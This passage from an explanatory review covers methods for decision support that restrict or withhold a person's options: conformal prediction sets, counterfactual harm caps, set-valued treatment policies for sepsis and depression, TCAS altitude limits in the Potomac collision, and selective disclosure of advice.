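Because each run ends with a set of the top k labels, the search considers every non-empty set that a conformal method could produce. Its result can't be worse than a conformal set, as long as the estimates are right. But it can miss the best set, as it does in the example. A single label's estimated accuracy is its probability, so every run starts with the most likely label and the search can never return labels 2 and 3 alone. This may be an advantage for a binding system in medicine, since few doctors would accept a list that deliberately hid the most likely diagnosis.

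In simulations based on real people's answers to noisy photographs, the greedy search matched an exhaustive one. It equalled the best conformal method's accuracy of 95.7% on the least noisy images, and reached 87.4% against 86.0% on the noisiest. Its lead was larger with weaker users. In one artificial task, where the person alone was right 45% of the time and the classifier about 90%, it reached 93.6% against 89.6%. In another artificial task, its sets were longer overall but two to three times less likely to contain both the right label and the one people most often mistake for it.

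All the simulated people behaved exactly as the choice model predicts, which favours a method built on that model. The search also loses the coverage guarantee, because it picks sets for their estimated accuracy rather than to meet a chosen error rate. That might still be worthwhile, since Hullman and colleagues point out that research on conformal prediction prioritises coverage over things decision makers may care about more, such as the consequences of a wrong decision.

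### Asking several experts

For cases that several people can review, *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the conformal set to decide whose opinions to count.

Every expert first answers without seeing the set, and the system ignores any expert whose answer falls outside it. It then uses the experts' confusion matrices to work out which label in the set the remaining answers support most strongly. It keeps each expert whose answer makes that label more than 50% likely. Those experts choose again from the set, and the system uses the majority's choice.

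In simulations on CIFAR-10H, this method reached 98.5% accuracy with five experts and a classifier that was 96.3% accurate alone. In the same test, Straitouri and colleagues' method for a single expert reached 97.7%, and a single unaided expert reached 95.2%. Much of the gain came from having more people, since an earlier method that combined several experts with a classifier, without restricting their choices, reached 97.9%.

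The calculation assumes the experts' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they share the same training or are looking at the same poor image. It also relies on very high coverage. Paat and Shen allowed the sets to omit the right answer in at most 0.1% of cases on CIFAR-10H and 1.1% on a second collection of photographs. At 90% coverage, the system would sometimes silence the experts who had spotted the right answer, because the set left it out.

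### Harm to people who would have been right

A set size that maximises average accuracy can still lead people to make some errors they would have avoided without the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and studies how to limit it.

A binding set causes harm when it omits the right answer and the person would have chosen that answer alone. Under counterfactual monotonicity, this is the only way it can cause harm. Working alone is equivalent to choosing from the full list, and anyone who chooses correctly from the full list would also choose correctly from a shorter one that contains the answer. The harm rate is therefore the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the set omits the right answer. A designer can calculate this from past unaided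 answers without exposing anyone to the system.

Under the weaker, testable assumption, the same records give only a range for the harm rate. Suppose people alone got 760 of 1,000 cases right, and the sets would omit the right answer in 50 cases, including 20 that people had got right. Those 20 cases make the harm rate at least 2%. Some people might also switch from right to wrong in the other 950 cases, where the set includes the right answer. The assumption is that people do no worse on average in those cases, so at least as many answers would have to switch from wrong to right. People alone got only 210 of the 950 wrong, so at most 210 answers can switch from right to wrong, and the harm rate could be anywhere from 2% to 23%. The range was often wide in the paper's own data too.

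To cap harm, the designer can use conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from omitted answers to other kinds of loss that shrink as sets get wider. The steps resemble those for choosing a coverage threshold:

1. Choose a cap, such as 1%.
2. For each width, count the calibration cases in which the person was right alone and the set omits the right answer.
3. Add one to the count and divide by the number of calibration cases plus one.
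4. Take the narrowest width for which the result is no higher than the cap. Every wider setting is also acceptable.

With 999 calibration cases and a 1% cap, the designer can accept up to nine harmful omissions. With fewer than 99 cases, no set width meets the cap, because the one omission added to the count exceeds 1% even if the calibration cases contain none. Like the coverage guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets and new cases, not for any particular patient. It bounds harm only if counterfactual monotonicity holds.

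Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs with five classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%. People alone were right 77% of the time. Every set that restricted people's choices caused some harm. Capping harm at 1% ruled out the most accurate set width, so a designer who insisted on that cap would have to accept lower accuracy. This pattern held for all five classifiers and also appeared in answers from people who had actually used the sets.

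The cap treats all mistakes as equally bad. In a clinic, missing one cancer might be worse than mistaking one harmless rash for another many times, so a designer would want to weight errors by severity before setting a limit. A cap on the average could also hide harm concentrated in one group of patients.

Another way to limit harm is to let the person go first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the person proposes a set, and the AI then removes some options and adds others. Harm here means that the AI removes the right answer from the person's set. The designer caps how often this may happen, and separately sets how often the AI must add the right answer when the person missed it.

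The shortest sets that meet both requirements provably use two thresholds, one for options the person listed and one for the rest. Suppose a doctor lists flu and pneumonia, and the AI assigns probabilities of 0.70 to flu, 0.02 to pneumonia and 0.20 to tuberculosis. If listed options need a probability of at least 0.05 and unlisted ones at least 0.15, the final set is flu and tuberculosis.

People may change what they propose once they learn how the AI responds, which would make old calibration cases unrepresentative. An online version instead adjusts the thresholds after each case. With a 5% cap, each wrongful removal loosens the threshold for listed options 19 times as much as each correct retention tightens it, so the adjustments cancel out when the AI removes one right answer in twenty. This works without assumptions about how people behave, but like the bandit, it needs the right answer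 after every case.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extended this to conversations, where a person may list the right answer, drop it and return to it later. Users define harm in advance. One rule protects an answer listed in the current round, and a stricter one protects any answer listed at any point. In an experiment with crowdworkers on picture puzzles, tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy predictably.

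## Restricting options when one decision leads to the next

Treating a patient changes their condition and therefore the choices the doctor will face next week, whereas the right label for a photograph stays the same whatever the person picks. In sequential problems like treatment, there is often no single correct option for a set to contain, so the designer needs a way to measure how well things can still turn out after each action.

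### The long-run value of an action

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the world is in some state and the person takes an action. The action brings a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result is, and leads to a new state that depends partly on chance. The state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future.

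Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, built a model of this kind from a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients. The state combined the patient's symptom score, grouped into four ranges, with the current treatment step, out of up to four. The actions were 19 treatments, and the reward was 1 if the patient reached remission and 0 otherwise.

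A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. An action's long-run value, or Q-value, is the total reward to expect from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(state, action) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, a treatment's value in the depression model is the patient's chance of eventual remission.

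### Keeping every action that is nearly the best

A set-valued policy gives a set of actions for each state instead of one. Milani Fard and Pineau, who introduced the idea, argued that the difference between the top few treatments may not matter medically, and that the doctor may know about side effects, costs or preferences that the model leaves out. They require that even a user who always picks the worst action in the set get at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best achievable total reward.

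*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) explains why it doesn't work to keep every action whose Q-value is within, say, 5% of the best. The usual Q-value is calculated as if every later choice will be the best one. But the user will be choosing from sets at later steps too, so the small losses add up.

Suppose a task has five steps, each offering one action worth 10 points and another worth 9, so the best total is 50. Taking the 9-point action at the first step and playing perfectly afterward gives 49, which is within 5% of the best. The same check also allows the 9-point action at steps 2, 3 and 4. A user who takes it all four times ends with 46 points, a loss of 8%.

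Tang and colleagues instead judge each action by the worst total that the later sets allow. In this example the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

| Step | Best total from here | 95% of it | Worst total after the 9-point action | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | no |
| 4 | 20 | 19 | 9 + 10 = 19 | yes |
| 3 | 30 | 28.5 | 9 + 19 = 28 | no |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 9 + 29 = 38 | yes |
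| 1 | 50 | 47.5 | 9 + 38 = 47 | no |

The worst possible total is now 48, a loss of 4%. The designer could distribute the permitted loss differently across the steps, for example by allowing the 9-point action at steps 1 and 2 instead. Milani Fard and Pineau searched for the sets with the most actions overall, but the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The backward calculation requires a task that never returns to an earlier state. If the task can return to one, adding an action to a set may lower the values so much that the action no longer qualifies, and the calculation can repeat without settling. In tests on tasks with loops, Tang and colleagues' algorithm usually settled when the permitted loss was small and later rewards counted for much less than immediate ones.

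Tang and colleagues also prefer a percentage limit to a fixed one in medicine. A loss of 0.05 is minor for a patient whose best achievable value is 0.9, but a quarter of the total for one whose best is 0.2.

In the depression model, a small allowance gave doctors some choice. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second step, the set grew from one treatment to two at ε = 0.015 and to four at ε = 0.02.

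Milani Fard and Pineau tested the idea on people with a simpler task. Players had ten clicks in Wikipedia to reach as many pages containing a target word as they could. Some players saw highlighted words chosen by a set-valued policy with ε = 0.1, and they were free to ignore the highlights.

| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
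| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

The experiment began with seven target words, but three did not attract enough players to analyse. For the other four, people with hints found significantly more pages than people without them, except when the word was "animal", where the computer was much weaker than the players. This fits the simulations of prediction sets, in which a person and a classifier gained most from each other when they were about equally accurate.

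### The sepsis experiment

Tang and colleagues applied their method to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. They grouped the patients' measurements, taken every four hours, into 750 states. Each action combined one of five volumes of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward, given only at the end, was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died in hospital.

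With a 5% allowance, half the states had more than one recommended treatment. Many sets grouped similar doses, which seems reasonable. More oddly, some grouped very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor with giving neither, implying that the two options are nearly equivalent. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that the outcome is the same either way. But doctors typically give such doses only to the sickest patients, so high doses would be associated with more deaths in the records even if they helped.

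The patients' actual treatment had an average value of 73.1. By two standard estimation methods, the best single-action policy scored 91.6 and 92.2, and the set-valued policy scored 84.3 and 89.7. Taken literally, 91.6 would mean that about 4% of patients died instead of about 14%, which is hard to believe. Tang and colleagues wanted to test whether the method could find sensible alternatives, and they do not present the figure as a clinical result. They stress that such policies are hard to evaluate.

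### Why past records are weak evidence

Doctors treated these patients without the new policy, so researchers estimate its value by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends, and often fill gaps with a model of the outcomes. The number of matching patients falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one patient in a thousand will have received its recommended treatment at ten steps in a row. Tang and colleagues worked around this problem by evaluating a looser policy that goes outside the set 1% of the time, which let them use 2,801 of their 4,189 test patients.

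Doctors also act on things the records omit, such as how a patient looks, and reweighting cannot correct for these. The reported uncertainty does not account for this problem either. The two estimates for the set-valued policy differ by 5.4 points, although their standard errors are only 0.63 and 0.32.

Sampling error alone can be large enough to hide any benefit. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) estimated a value of −5.40 for its sepsis policy and −6.13 for clinicians, where higher is better. The difference of 0.73 is smaller than either standard error (2.10 and 1.82). The data are compatible with better treatment decisions, which is the paper's interpretation, but also with no improvement or some harm.

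Sets add a further difficulty, because their value depends on which option the clinician would pick. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes two models of this choice. In the first, the clinician picks at random from the set, which gives a lower bound on the set's value if real clinicians choose better than chance. In the second, the clinician picks each treatment in the set in proportion to how often doctors gave it to similar patients in the past. The second model is more realistic, unless seeing the set changes how doctors choose.

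### Allowing for a wrong model

A set that looks safe under one estimated model may be unsafe under another that fits the evidence equally well. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, therefore require every set to stay within a loss limit under all plausible models. They measure the loss under each model against the best result possible under that same model. Otherwise, a set could exceed the limit merely because one model predicts worse outcomes than another for every treatment.

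Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, even when each set contains a single action. Testing only the extreme values of the uncertain probabilities can miss larger losses in between. In one small example, the loss was 1.43 at the worst extreme but 1.63 at an intermediate point. Song and Marrero instead calculate an upper bound on the loss. They start from a policy that passes and try adding actions one at a time, keeping each one that leaves the bound within the limit. The guarantee covers any sequence of choices within the sets.

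The method was tested on simulated blood-pressure treatment for a population representing 32.0 million adults with more than one admissible treatment. The limit on lost health was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. The method could offer certified alternatives to 93.6% of these adults. When it ignored uncertainty about future blood pressure and cholesterol, its sets met the limit for only 0.2% of them. With the worst choices in the certified sets, patients lost an average of 0.0067 quality-adjusted life-years, or about two and a half days in full health.

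These results are about models and depend on the range of forecasts being wide enough to include the truth. No doctor or patient has used the sets.

### Tuning the sets to real users

A worst-case guarantee protects against a user who always picks the worst action in the set. Real users do better, so the guarantee may rule out actions that would have done no harm. The wildfire system that Straitouri and colleagues built in 2025 drops the guarantee and sets the width of the set according to how well people perform.

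An AI agent estimates the long-run value of each available action, and the system rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out the random noise for now, the rule is:

keep an action if its scaled value ≥ the best scaled value − ε

Suppose four actions have scaled values of 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. At ε = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.90, so the person chooses between two actions. At ε = 0.25 the cut-off is 0.75 and three actions remain. At ε = 1 the person can choose any of the four.

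Tang and colleagues warned about this simple cut-off because the agent's values assume good play later on. This problem matters less here because the designer chooses ε based on people's total scores, which already include any accumulated losses.

#### Why the rule includes noise

Without noise, the second action in the example would appear as soon as ε reached 0.05, and people's scores could jump. A jump makes the best ε hard to find, because testing one value gives little information about nearby values.

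At each step, the system therefore draws one random number and adds it to every scaled value except the highest. The number comes from a half-normal distribution, a bell curve with its negative values made positive, so the noise can add actions to the set but never remove them. The wildfire study used a noise scale of σ = 0.01. At that scale, the second action enters the set about 5% of the time at ε = 0.03, 32% at ε = 0.04, and always at ε = 0.05 or above.

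Straitouri and colleagues proved that the expected total reward is then Lipschitz continuous in ε, which means that its slope has a fixed limit:

change in expected reward ≤ L × change in ε, where L = 2√2 · r / (σ√π · (1 − γ)²)

Here r is the largest possible reward or penalty at one step. The limit does not depend on the number of actions, but it is extremely loose. With σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, L is about 1.6 million times r. The proof shows that the curve has no jumps, but it gives no practical idea of how steep the curve is. For their own search, Straitouri and colleagues set L to 150.

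#### Zooming in on the best ε

The search is a bandit algorithm, like the one for prediction sets, except that ε can take any value from 0 to 1 and each trial is a whole game. It works like this:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Have people play several games with ε at the midpoint of each interval, and average the scores.
3. Discard any interval whose average is more than (2 + L/2) × the interval's length below the highest average.
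4. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games per midpoint.

The margin in step 3 allows for sampling error and for the chance that another point in the interval scores better than the midpoint. The margin halves each round, so the search focuses on an ever narrower range. With the study's settings, each midpoint got 4 games in the first round, then 16, then 64.

For n games, the proved bound on the gap between the chosen ε and the best one shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+β)). The designer sets β, which controls how fast the number of games per midpoint grows, and d is larger when near-best values of ε are spread more widely. With β = 2 and d = 1, halving the bound takes eight times as many games. However, the study used β = 2, and at that value the proof's formula for the probability that the bound fails gives more than 1, so the proof provides no guarantee.

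The better evidence comes from a replay of the study's data, in which the search came closer to the best ε than spreading the games evenly over 100 intervals did. The search still needed many games. One reported run was allowed 30,000, nearly twice as many as people had actually played.

### The wildfire game

The game takes place on a 10 × 10 grid of forest. Burning tiles spread fire to their neighbours at random, with a higher chance where the trees are dense, and burn out after three steps. At each step the player puts out one burning tile from the action set. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

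Each of the 1,600 participants played ten games. The AI agent had trained on 150,000 simulated games and played much better than people did alone. The value of ε varied from game to game, ranging from 0 to 1.

People did best when ε was around 0.1. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent's. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the first figure is best read as about 30% less forest lost.

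Most of that gain came from the agent. A player who carried out its top choice would also have done far better than people alone. Human choice added 2.31%, a small margin. Straitouri and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.01) for games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12. But they tried dozens of values of ε, and the highest of many noisy averages tends to overstate the true best. Players beat the agent at several values of ε, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

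The game may also understate what people can contribute. The agent saw the full state of the forest, so players had no private information to add. A doctor who has talked to the patient, or a fire officer who knows which crew is exhausted, would know things the system doesn't. No one has yet tested this kind of action set where people have such information. Straitouri and colleagues call their game a toy task and note that the system considers only average reward, so high-stakes uses would need additional protection for safety and fairness.

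The system also uses one ε for every state. People may judge a small fire well but be overwhelmed by several large ones. If so, they should have more freedom when facing the small fire. Letting ε vary might increase the gain, but the designer would then have to find many good values, and finding one took thousands of games.

### When the outcome depends on the action

Calibrating a prediction set requires past cases with known right answers. Treatment records do not contain these, because each patient receives one treatment and nobody sees how the others would have worked.

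Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues propose two ways around this problem for single decisions. The simpler one estimates a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome, finds the highest lower limit, and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high. Suppose the intervals for survival are 70–80% for treatment A, 66–76% for B and 55–65% for C. The highest lower limit is 70%, so the set is A and B. If the intervals are valid, the set contains a best treatment with the chosen probability for every kind of patient, a guarantee that ordinary conformal prediction lacks. But valid intervals are hard to get, and the sets can be large.

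Their other method uses an existing algorithm to estimate the best treatment for each past patient, then calibrates on those estimates. Wrong estimates can make the sets too narrow, so the method replaces a share of all the estimates with random treatments, which widens the sets. Under certain assumptions, replacing enough of them restores the coverage guarantee, but the share needed depends on quantities nobody can observe.

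This second method gave most patients a choice of hormone doses when tested on records of 18,538 fertility treatment cycles. Reducing the randomness removed high doses first and kept the middle ones. In a separate test on 32,480 accident records, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion, every method's estimated results were close to what clinicians had achieved, so there was no sign that the sets would save more lives.

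Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, take a different approach and build a set of likely outcomes for each action. Their example is a shop deciding whether to email a customer. They score the possible results like this:

| | Customer visits the website | Customer does not visit |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Send nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Suppose a customer will probably visit if the shop sends an email and probably won't otherwise. Considering only the likely outcome of each action, the worst scores are 0.90 for sending and 0.40 for not sending, so the shop should send the email. A method that uses one set of outcomes for both actions would have to include both "visit" and "no visit". The worst scores would then be 0.10 for sending and 0.25 for not sending, and the shop would wrongly decide not to send it.

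The chosen action's set can be unreliable even if each action's set is reliable separately. Suppose the sets for two actions each omit the true outcome in 10% of cases, and never in the same case. A set that omits a bad outcome makes its action look better than it is, so the rule may choose that action every time this happens. The chosen action's set would then be wrong in 20% of cases. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage only for the outcome of the action the rule selects. They first use part of the data to fix which action the rule will choose. They then calibrate on past cases where the person received that action, giving more weight to cases where the person was unlikely to receive it.

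In a test on 64,000 customer records from a marketing experiment, coverage stayed close to the target. At the chosen confidence level, the method guaranteed a higher score than using a single set for both actions. The experiment assigned emails at random, so these estimates avoid the main weakness of hospital records.

The method currently chooses the action for the person. A designer could instead show every action with its likely outcomes, but the coverage guarantee would not automatically apply to whichever action the person chose.

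## Ruling out unsafe options and withholding advice

The methods described so far drop an option because it scores worse than others. Sometimes a designer wants to drop an option regardless of its score, because the scores don't account for some danger. The simplest way to do this is with a fixed rule, and TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, has several.

### How TCAS limits its advice near the ground

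An instruction to descend is dangerous when the aircraft is already low. TCAS takes the aircraft's height above the ground from the radio altimeter and blocks more kinds of advice as that height falls:

| Height above ground | What TCAS stops issuing |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | instructions to descend faster |
| Below 1,100 feet | instructions to descend |
| Below 1,000 feet | all resolution advisories |
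| Below 500 feet | all spoken alerts, including "Traffic, Traffic" |

These heights come from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Each has a margin of 100 feet either way, so a descending aircraft can get resolution advisories down to 900 feet, while a climbing one gets none until 1,100 feet. The margin stops the limits from switching on and off over hilly ground, according to *Low level events* (2016), an issue of the ACAS II Bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. The bulletin gives the highest limit as 1,550 feet, while the NTSB report gives 1,450.

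If a descend advisory is already on display when the aircraft passes 1,100 feet, TCAS changes it to an instruction not to climb. The pilot still gets some protection from the other aircraft without having to fly towards the ground.

The two sources give different reasons for the limits. The ACAS II Bulletin says they prevent collisions with terrain. That explains the first two rows of the table, but not why TCAS also withholds instructions to climb. The NTSB attributes the limits to nuisance alerts. With the original limits, aircraft waiting to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these alerts, but nobody lowered the limits afterwards.

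A fixed rule also needs a default for when its input is missing. Without a valid radio altimeter reading, TCAS sets ground level to 100,000 feet below sea level, so none of the height limits apply. The crew keeps its protection against other aircraft but could get an instruction to descend when it is already close to the ground. TCAS also stops issuing resolution advisories during a ground-proximity or wind-shear warning and for ten seconds afterwards, so a crew does not get a descend instruction along with a warning to pull up.

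The limits can withhold advice during a real near miss, as a case in the bulletin shows. A Fokker F27 was landing when a light aircraft passed about 260 metres away at almost the same height. The encounter met the conditions for a resolution advisory, but the Fokker had already descended below 900 feet, so its crew got only a traffic advisory. Neither pilot saw the other aircraft.

### The collision near Washington

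On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's TCAS had issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. It issued no resolution advisory, because the jet was below 900 feet.

PSA trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The spoken alert gave no direction, so the pilots, who were turning to line up with the runway at night, would have had to check a display to know where to look. Investigators had two other crews fly the same approach in a simulator and respond to a traffic advisory. The pilots in one crew rated their workload at 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. Both pilots in the other crew rated it at 7, which on that scale means more than a pilot can tolerate.

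The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but that its alerting criteria and height limits kept it from preventing the collision. The NTSB also found many problems unrelated to TCAS, including a helicopter route that could leave only about 75 feet of vertical separation from landing aircraft.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each set-up, varying the errors in the aircraft's position data, to find out what different limits would have done. The simulations included ACAS Xa for airplanes and ACAS Xr for helicopters, which both belong to ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS.

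| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II gives resolution advisories down to 300 feet | more than 65% |
| The jet has ACAS Xa, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | more than 90% |
| The helicopter has ACAS Xr, and the jet's limits stay the same | more than 50% |

A near collision here means that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS Xa currently has the same height limits as TCAS II. With those limits unchanged, ACAS Xa would have given the crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory.

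One limitation is that the simulated pilots obeyed every resolution advisory within five seconds. A larger one is that every run was a version of the same encounter. The simulations are strong evidence that lower limits would have helped that night, but they can't show how many unnecessary alerts or risky manoeuvres close to the ground lower limits would cause on ordinary landings.

The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether the limits in ACAS Xa could safely be lowered and, if so, to require the revised system on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. It also wanted spoken traffic advisories to include the other aircraft's position. The NTSB later objected that legislation called the ALERT Act did not fully implement its recommendations on the limits, because the act requires the evaluation but then only has a rulemaking committee consider the results.

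Lower limits would not help against every low-flying aircraft. Some older transponders don't report whether an aircraft is on the ground. TCAS II treats an aircraft with one of these transponders as on the ground whenever it appears to be less than 360 feet above the ground, and issues no advisories about it. A designer who changes one fixed rule has to check whether another rule blocks the same advice.

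### Limiting changes of dose in sepsis treatment

Medical recommenders can have similar blind spots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that learn how to dose intravenous fluids and vasopressors from patient records. These systems consider only the patient's current state when recommending a vasopressor dose, which the paper identifies as a hazard. Two patients with the same measurements would get the same recommendation, even if one was already on a high dose and the other on none. Following the recommendation could suddenly change one patient's dose by a large amount.

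A natural constraint limits how far the dose may move in one step. Suppose there are five dose levels, from 0 to 4, the patient is on level 1, and the dose may change by at most one level. Like the wildfire system, the recommender keeps every action whose scaled value is within 0.1 of the best.

| Dose level | Scaled value | Within 0.1 of the best? | Allowed by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | no | yes |
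| 1 | 0.88 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.97 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1.00 | yes | no |

If the system builds the set first and applies the rule afterwards, the doctor is left with only level 2. For a patient on level 0, the same order would leave no options at all. If the system applies the rule first, the best allowed value is 0.93, the cut-off falls to 0.83, and the doctor can choose between levels 1 and 2. It therefore makes sense to remove forbidden actions before comparing the rest.

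The rule also changes the value of each action. The values in the table were calculated on the assumption that any dose will be available at the next step. Under the rule, a patient on level 0 needs four steps to reach level 4, so an early increase becomes more valuable for someone who is getting worse. The designer should recalculate the values with the rule in place and include the current dose in the patient's state.

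A rule like this can also create a hazard. If the system makes recommendations every four hours, as in the sepsis records that Tang and colleagues used, a patient would reach level 4 twelve hours after the first increase. Someone whose blood pressure is collapsing can't wait that long, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies.

Problems of this kind are easier to find by studying how doctors will use the system than by studying the algorithm alone. The same group's *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (2021) therefore begins its safety analysis with a model of the clinical workflow. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes a related project on the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The researchers set safety requirements and then gathered evidence at each stage, from data collection to deployment. This evidence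 could lead to changes in the next version.

### What a filter does to coverage

A fixed rule also affects the coverage of a prediction set. Suppose a conformal method builds sets that contain the right answer in 95% of cases, and a filter then deletes some of the listed answers. Coverage falls only in cases where the set contained the right answer and the filter deleted it. Therefore:

coverage after filtering ≥ coverage before filtering − share of cases in which the filter rules out the right answer

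If the filter rules out the right answer in 2% of cases, coverage can fall from 95% to 93%. Out of 1,000 cases, the original sets contain the right answer in 950, and the filter rules it out in 20. If all 20 are among the 950, 930 sets still contain the right answer. If the original sets had already missed the answer in eight of the 20, the filter removes it from only 12 sets, and coverage is 93.8%.

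A filter that rules out only impossible answers, such as complications of pregnancy in a patient who cannot be pregnant, shortens the sets without reducing coverage. In practice, it will sometimes remove the correct answer because the patient's record is wrong. The designer can estimate how often this happens by running the filter on past cases with known answers, but it takes many cases to show that errors are rare. Even if the filter makes no mistakes in 150 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

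The designer can restore the guarantee by fixing the filter in advance and giving every answer it rules out an infinitely bad score, both in the calibration cases and in new ones. Calibration then accounts for the filter's mistakes by setting a looser threshold. If the filter rules out the correct answer in 2% of cases, the sets need to cover about 97% of the remaining cases to reach 95% overall, so they get longer.

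This approach stops working when the filter is wrong in more than about 5% of the calibration cases. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the recommendation set includes every answer, even the forbidden ones. The designer has to improve the filter, accept lower coverage or give up the rule.

A filter can also leave a set empty. The remedy suggested earlier for empty sets, showing the full list with a notice, would bring back the options the filter removed. The system could instead list only the permitted options or give no advice.

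### Advising only when it helps

A system may also have good reason to give no advice when every option is safe. Advice can be costly to obtain, as with an invasive medical test, and it can mislead a person who would have been right alone. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, developed a method for deciding case by case, which they call selective disclosure. It estimates how much the advice would reduce the user's chance of error. They call this reduction the value of information:

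value of information = chance of error without advice − chance of error with advice

Consider four equally common kinds of case:

| Case | Error without advice | Error with advice | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| B | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| C | 45% | 44% | 1 point |
| D | 10% | 16% | −6 points |

If the system can advise in only half the cases, it should advise in A and B. With no limit, it should also advise in C, but it should never advise in D. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy always has this form. It advises when the value is above a threshold, which is the higher of zero and the level at which the budget runs out.

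*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) earlier applied a similar idea to series of decisions. The designer sets a penalty for each piece of advice, because constant advice is annoying. The system gives advice only if the value of advising now and following the best advice policy afterwards exceeds the value of leaving the person alone for the rest of the task by at least that penalty.

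#### Estimating the value of advice

The designer collects answers from one group of people who receive advice and another group who don't, then estimates each group's error rate. The groups have to be comparable, which random assignment makes likely. The resulting policy suits an average user and may be wrong for an unusually skilled one.

Giacchetta and colleagues found that the estimates improved when they treated each possible answer separately, since advice may reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. For an email that may be fraudulent, the calculation is

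chance of error = P(fraud) × P(user misses a fraud) + P(legitimate) × P(user flags a legitimate email)

Suppose that people miss 30% of frauds and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate emails without advice, but miss 10% and wrongly flag 30% with it. If an email has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, the error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 24% without advice and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 16% with it, so advice reduces the error rate by 8 percentage points. If the chance of fraud is only 30%, the same advice raises the error rate from 16% to 24%.

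Because these are estimates, the system will sometimes advise when it shouldn't. Let b be the share of cases in which it gives advice, t the threshold and e the typical size of the estimation errors (their root mean square). Then

increase in errors compared with never advising ≤ √b × e − t × b

With b = 0.25, e = 0.10 and t = 0.05, the system can be at most 3.75 percentage points worse than no advice. A second bound compares the system with the best possible policy. If that policy also advises in a quarter of cases, the gap is at most √(0.25 + 0.25) × 0.10, or about 7 percentage points. This bound can be much too pessimistic, because estimation errors do no harm when both policies do the same thing.

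### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

Giacchetta and colleagues compared their rule for when to give advice with one that may seem simpler, which is to give advice whenever a case is difficult for a classifier. They tested both rules on answers that people had already given, with and without advice.

On a set of emails, advice lowered people's average accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Accuracy reached about 81% with selective disclosure when it could give advice in up to 30% of cases. The uncertainty rule never did better than giving no advice, and its accuracy fell steadily as it was allowed to give advice in more cases.

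Uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much advice would help. Both the person and the classifier may misjudge a badly blurred photograph, so advice would help little. A well-written scam might fool most people but have features that a classifier easily recognises. Advice would be very valuable there, but the uncertainty rule would withhold it. Reversing the rule, so that the system gives advice only when the classifier is confident, would use much of the budget on cases that people get right anyway. Neither version accounts for how often people are wrong alone or how they react to the advice. An uncertainty score also can't be negative, so it can't mark the cases in which advice does harm.

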